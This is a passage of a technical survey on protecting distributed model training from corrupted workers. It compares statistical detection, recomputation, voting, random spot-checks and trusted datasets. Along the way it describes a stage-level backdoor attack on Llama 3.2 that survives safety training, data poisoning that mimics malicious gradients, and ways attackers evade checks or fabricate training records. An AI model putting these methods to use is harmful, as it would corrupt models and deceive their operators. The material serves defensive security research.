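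*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for pipelines that run over the internet, where each batch may pass through a different combination of machines. Trusted computers between the stages inspect everything that passes. They keep a running average of recent activations and gradients for each stage, and measure in several ways how far each new message is from it. A message beyond the normal range counts as a violation. The defence bans a worker at its fifth violation, although 100 clean steps in a row remove one from its count. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation.

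The defence was tested on training runs with as many as 176 workers and language models of up to 4 billion parameters, larger than any in the published tests of attacks on gradient aggregation. It reached F1 scores above 90%, where F1 combines the share of corrupted workers it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct. One of the attacks adapted the idea of Baruch and colleagues to activations, keeping the false values near the edge of the normal range.

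Across more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL detected the most damaging attacks most reliably but sometimes missed weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacks it misses hardly affect the loss. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to stop training, but much less reassuring if the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, which need not affect the loss either.

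The defence also assumes that the first and last stages are honest, that more than half the workers at every other stage are honest, and that training starts with a period without attackers so that the system can learn what is normal. In a datacenter, the trusted computers would also have to keep up with links that carry tens of gigabytes per second.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, show that when a model is split into stages, an attacker who controls one stage can plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on conversations about finance, with the model split into four stages and the attacker in control of the second. The attacker never saw the training text or the model's output. The attack barely changed the validation loss, but when a harmful request contained a trigger word, the share of safe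 responses fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

This attack targeted the fine-tuning of a small model, and the attacker knew the original model and which layers it controlled. It also held the only copy of its stage, so there was no other copy to compare it with. In a datacenter run, honest replicas hold identical parameters, so comparing them would easily reveal a change to one copy. That comparison fails if each share of the parameters has a single GPU that updates it and sends the result to the other replicas, as in Llama 3's run, because every copy would then contain the same change.

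## Can recomputing the work catch what statistics miss?

Recomputing a gradient can expose an error of almost any size, because it tests whether the gradient is correct for the worker's assigned data, while statistical rules test only whether it resembles the other gradients. Once the parameters, the examples and any random seeds are fixed, the computation has one correct result, so an attacker can no longer pass off an error as the normal variation among honest workers' gradients.

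In the one-parameter model, where the honest noise was 0.4, a corrupted worker whose correct result is 1.8 can send 1.9, and neither a median nor a filter will flag it. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same examples gets 1.8, so the attacker can hide only changes as small as rounding error. The f/(n − 2f) limit on squared error does not apply to recomputation, because it covers only rules that use nothing but the n gradients.

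### Repeating all of the work

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has 2f + 1 workers compute every gradient, where f is the maximum number of corrupted workers, and the server takes a majority vote. At least f + 1 copies are honest and identical, so they win the vote. With only 2f copies, f corrupted workers could all send the same wrong vector and force a tie. The paper proves that no scheme can always recover the exact sum of the gradients with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each on average.

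With f = 1, three workers compute each gradient. Suppose six workers would normally compute gradients of 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, one each, with an average of 2.0:

1. The server puts workers 1 to 3 in one group and workers 4 to 6 in another.
2. Everyone in the first group computes the first three gradients and adds them up, which gives 5.2. The second group does the same with the other three and gets 6.8.
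3. Worker 2 is corrupted and sends 5.3. The server has received 5.2, 5.3 and 5.2, so it uses 5.2.
4. The server adds 5.2 and 6.8 and divides by six, which gives exactly 2.0.

The trained model is therefore identical to one trained without an attacker, however noisy the honest workers' gradients are. The vote also works if the attacker corrupts different workers at every step, a tactic that defeats defences based on tracking workers over time.

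The drawback is that tolerating 5 corrupted workers out of 25 takes 11 times the computation. In the 2018 tests with ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, 5 of 45 workers were corrupted, and computing time rose from 1.6 to about 21 seconds per step. The whole step slowed by a smaller factor, from 30 seconds with plain averaging to about 68, because communication was slow in both cases. In a run that spends most of its time computing, the slowdown would be closer to elevenfold.

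Chen and colleagues tested only crude attacks, such as reversing gradients and multiplying them by 100. This limitation matters less for a majority vote than for a statistical rule, because the vote rejects small errors as reliably as large ones.

Detecting an error takes fewer copies of a calculation than correcting it. With f = 1, two copies are enough to detect an error, and a third worker needs to repeat the calculation only if the two disagree.

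### Combining fewer copies with a robust rule

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents Aspis, a method that tolerates a few wrong gradients. With 15 workers, 3 of them corrupted, Aspis can use three copies of each gradient, while DRACO needs seven. It splits the batch into 455 small shares, one for every possible group of three workers, and looks for a set of 12 workers that agree on every share they have in common.

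If the corrupted workers distort everything they compute, they disagree with every honest worker, and the server can identify them. They do better by colluding to disagree with only three honest workers, sending correct results on any share that involves one of the other nine. The server then finds two groups of 12 that agree internally and can't tell which is honest. It falls back on a majority vote for each share and then takes the median of the 455 results. The attackers can win the vote on at most 10 shares, or 2.2%, whereas without redundancy they would control 20% of the gradients.

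The final update improves less than one would expect from those percentages. Each small share contains only 1/455 of the batch, so its gradient is about 5.5 times as noisy as a full worker's share. If the noise is normally distributed, three corrupted workers out of 15 can shift an ordinary median by about 0.3σ, where σ is the noise of one full share. Ten corrupted shares out of 455 can shift the median by about 0.16σ. Using the same extra computation for batches three times as large would reduce the shift to about 0.18σ, so Aspis is only slightly better than larger batches against colluding attackers.

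Aspis has a greater advantage when it can identify the attackers. A variant, Aspis+, needs fewer shares and reshuffles the assignments at every step. It identified all the corrupted workers within about five steps when the same workers stayed corrupted for a while and colluded only to a limited extent.

*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) uses redundancy to bring the honest workers' vectors closer together, without checking any answers. Workers take overlapping sets of data shares, and each combines the gradients from its set. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule. If each of 25 workers takes 5 of 25 shares, the squared noise in the honest vectors falls to about a sixth.

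With shuffled data, making batches five times as large would reduce it to a fifth without any overlap. Overlapping shares should help more when they contain different kinds of data, because larger batches don't remove those differences.

### Checking a random sample

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, repeat only a small part of the work and ban workers that fail a check. Their protocol doesn't need a reliable server, which a datacenter run usually lacks as well:

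1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so any other worker can repeat the calculation.
2. Each worker publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that stops it from changing the gradient later.
3. Each worker combines one slice of everyone's gradients, using centred clipping.
4. The workers jointly generate a random number that no attacker can predict or influence. It selects a few validators and one worker for each of them to check.
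5. A validator recomputes that worker's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step. If the hashes differ, it accuses the worker. Everyone then repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong.

A separate test catches workers that combine their slice incorrectly, which is a risk in datacenter runs too.

#### The chance of escaping

Suppose a worker faces an independent check with probability p at each step. It gets away with one dishonest step with probability 1 − p, so it gets away with k of them with probability

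(1 − p)ᵏ

On average, the check that catches it comes at its 1/p-th dishonest step.

| Chance of a check per step | 1 dishonest step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 34.9% | 0.003% | almost zero |

The size of the error doesn't affect these odds. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, a shift of 0.01σ is caught after about 100 steps on average, whereas it would take 250,000 steps to stand out in a running total. Spreading out the dishonest steps doesn't help the attacker either, because the chance of being caught depends only on how many there are.

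In a run with 128 replicas, recomputing one randomly chosen replica's gradient per step adds about 0.8% to the computation. A replica that cancels a tenth of every update would be caught after about 128 steps on average, having set training back by roughly 13 steps. But an attack that needs only ten steps would finish undetected 92% of the time.

The check also comes after the update, so the server has to limit the damage from each step. It does this by clipping, and the bans limit the number of dishonest steps. Together, clipping and bans improve the convergence guarantee. When the goal is to reduce the gradient's length to ε, the number of steps required by ordinary noise grows as 1/ε⁴, but the number added by the attack grows only as 1/ε². With worker momentum and centred clipping alone, both grow as 1/ε⁴.

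#### The experiments under attack

In the 2021 experiments, 16 workers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and seven of them started attacking after 1,000 steps. The attacks included reversed gradients, false labels, inner product manipulation and the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except the small shifts, which required two validators, using an eighth of the computation. The protocol usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by only 0.6%.

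*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* also reports training ALBERT-large, a language model, from scratch on 64 machines, 31 of them corrupted. Four validators per step were enough to ban all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss caught up with the normal curve after about 150 steps. The researchers tested only two conspicuous attacks, once each. They left out small shifts and inner product manipulation because those attacks would have needed an extra round of communication at every step.

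#### Checking a finished run

The same arithmetic applies to checks after training. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a trainer committed to saved checkpoints, and a verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen 50-step segments from them. Some trainers skipped part of the training and filled the gap in their records with slightly altered statistics from genuine steps. No statistical detector in the study distinguished these runs from honest ones much better than chance.

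Re-running segments did catch fabricated work. If a trainer fabricates 10% of a run, the formula gives a 35% chance of escaping ten checks, and in the tests between 31% and 49% of such runs escaped. None escaped when half the run was fabricated. However, if a trainer tampers with a single segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, the verifier has only a 1.5% to 12% chance of selecting that segment. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters.

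### Using a small trusted dataset

In federated learning, the server can't repeat the participants' work because it doesn't have their data. It can still compute a gradient on a small dataset of its own. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use this clean gradient only in the directions where the workers are least reliable:

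1. The server removes workers whose gradients are outliers in the directions of greatest variance.
2. In the p directions that still vary most, it uses the clean gradient.
3. In all other directions, it uses the average of the remaining workers.

The clean gradient is accurate enough in a few directions but too noisy for the whole model. With N clean examples, its squared error is at most dσ²/N over all d directions but only pσ²/N over p directions, where σ² is the largest variance of a single example's gradient in any direction. For a network with 25,000 parameters and 50 clean examples, the error is up to 22σ over all directions but only about 0.3σ over five.

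The method can work even when most workers are corrupted. If a fraction α of the workers are honest, each has b examples, and the attacker corrupts workers at random, the error is of the order of

(σ/√α) · (1/√N + 1/√b)

Liu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the bound assumes at least on the order of d/α workers, which is hundreds of millions for a model with 100 million parameters and 20% honest workers.

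The MNIST test had only 500 workers, so it didn't meet this condition either. With 80% of the workers corrupted, the method still beat two earlier methods that also use clean data, but with 20% corrupted, its advantage was slight. The attackers sent random noise or reversed gradients, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles small, steady shifts.

A datacenter operator has the opposite problem, with plenty of its own data but perhaps few machines it can trust. It would probably gain more by using its trusted machines to recheck the others' gradients.

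### What if the checkers are corrupted?

A corrupted validator can choose not to report another attacker. In the 16-worker experiment, any of the other 15 workers could check a given attacker, but only nine of them were honest. With one validator per step, an attacker therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of being checked, but only about a 1 in 27 chance of being checked by an honest worker. False accusations don't help the attacker, because everyone repeats the disputed calculation and bans the accuser.

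DRACO and Aspis rely on a reliable server to count the votes, and SciCheck relies on an honest verifier. All these schemes also assume that the copies fail independently. If an attacker alters software that every machine runs, all the copies may contain the same error and therefore agree. A separate implementation on trusted hardware could reveal the error.

### Rounding differences

Two honest machines can get different answers from the same calculation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 as part of a matrix multiplication. The exact answer is 0.002, but Nvidia's A100 GPU returns 0.0020 and its L40S GPU returns 0. A small number can vanish when a chip adds it to a large one, so the result depends on the order of the additions and on how many digits the chip keeps.

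A majority vote that requires identical vectors would treat such a difference as an attack. One remedy is to make the results identical. According to *DiFR* (2025), which covers running trained models, software that always adds in the same order can achieve this if the model, program and device stay the same. ByteDance already relies on healthy machines producing identical outputs when it searches for faulty ones. When the checker has different hardware, Hawkeye can reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor if the checker knows which GPU did the work. It matched every result in tests on three generations of Nvidia chips.

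The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that recomputed fine-tuning matched the original closely, but the differences grew as the recomputed stretch got longer. Checking one step at a time therefore allows a tighter tolerance.

An attacker can still introduce any error that falls within the check's tolerance. In the earlier example with 128 replicas, suppose the check allows an error of up to 0.1% of the length of a replica's gradient. One corrupted replica could then move the average by about 0.009% of the true gradient's length per step, compared with 9% for a vector disguised as ordinary noise.

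A loose tolerance gives much less protection. For the image classifier in SciCheck, GPU rounding raised the tolerance to as much as 84% of the distance the parameters moved during a segment. One fabricated run passed even though the verifier sampled a segment in which the trainer had skipped 15 of the 50 steps.

### Correct work on the wrong data

Recomputation can't catch a worker that correctly processes poisoned data. A validator that fetches the examples from a trusted store will detect when a worker has substituted its own, but if the poisoned examples are already in the store, honest workers will compute harmful gradients and pass every check.

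Such gradients can be as damaging as some deliberate gradient attacks. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) constructed images whose gradients imitate a malicious one, including the small shift used by Baruch and colleagues. They tested the images on CIFAR-10 with a small network, plain gradient descent and averaging. With poisoned images making up 1% of each batch, three of the four runs diverged. MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% corruption, accepted more than 90% of the poisoned images' gradients.

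The attack was weaker overall than sending malicious gradients directly, because the attacker can adjust only 3,072 values in each image and so can't reproduce every gradient. With Adam, the attack slowed training but didn't stop it. The attacker also had to see the current parameters and make new images at every step, which would be difficult if the operator fixed the training data in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues note that earlier attacks that poisoned a neural network's data once, before training, reduced performance only slightly.
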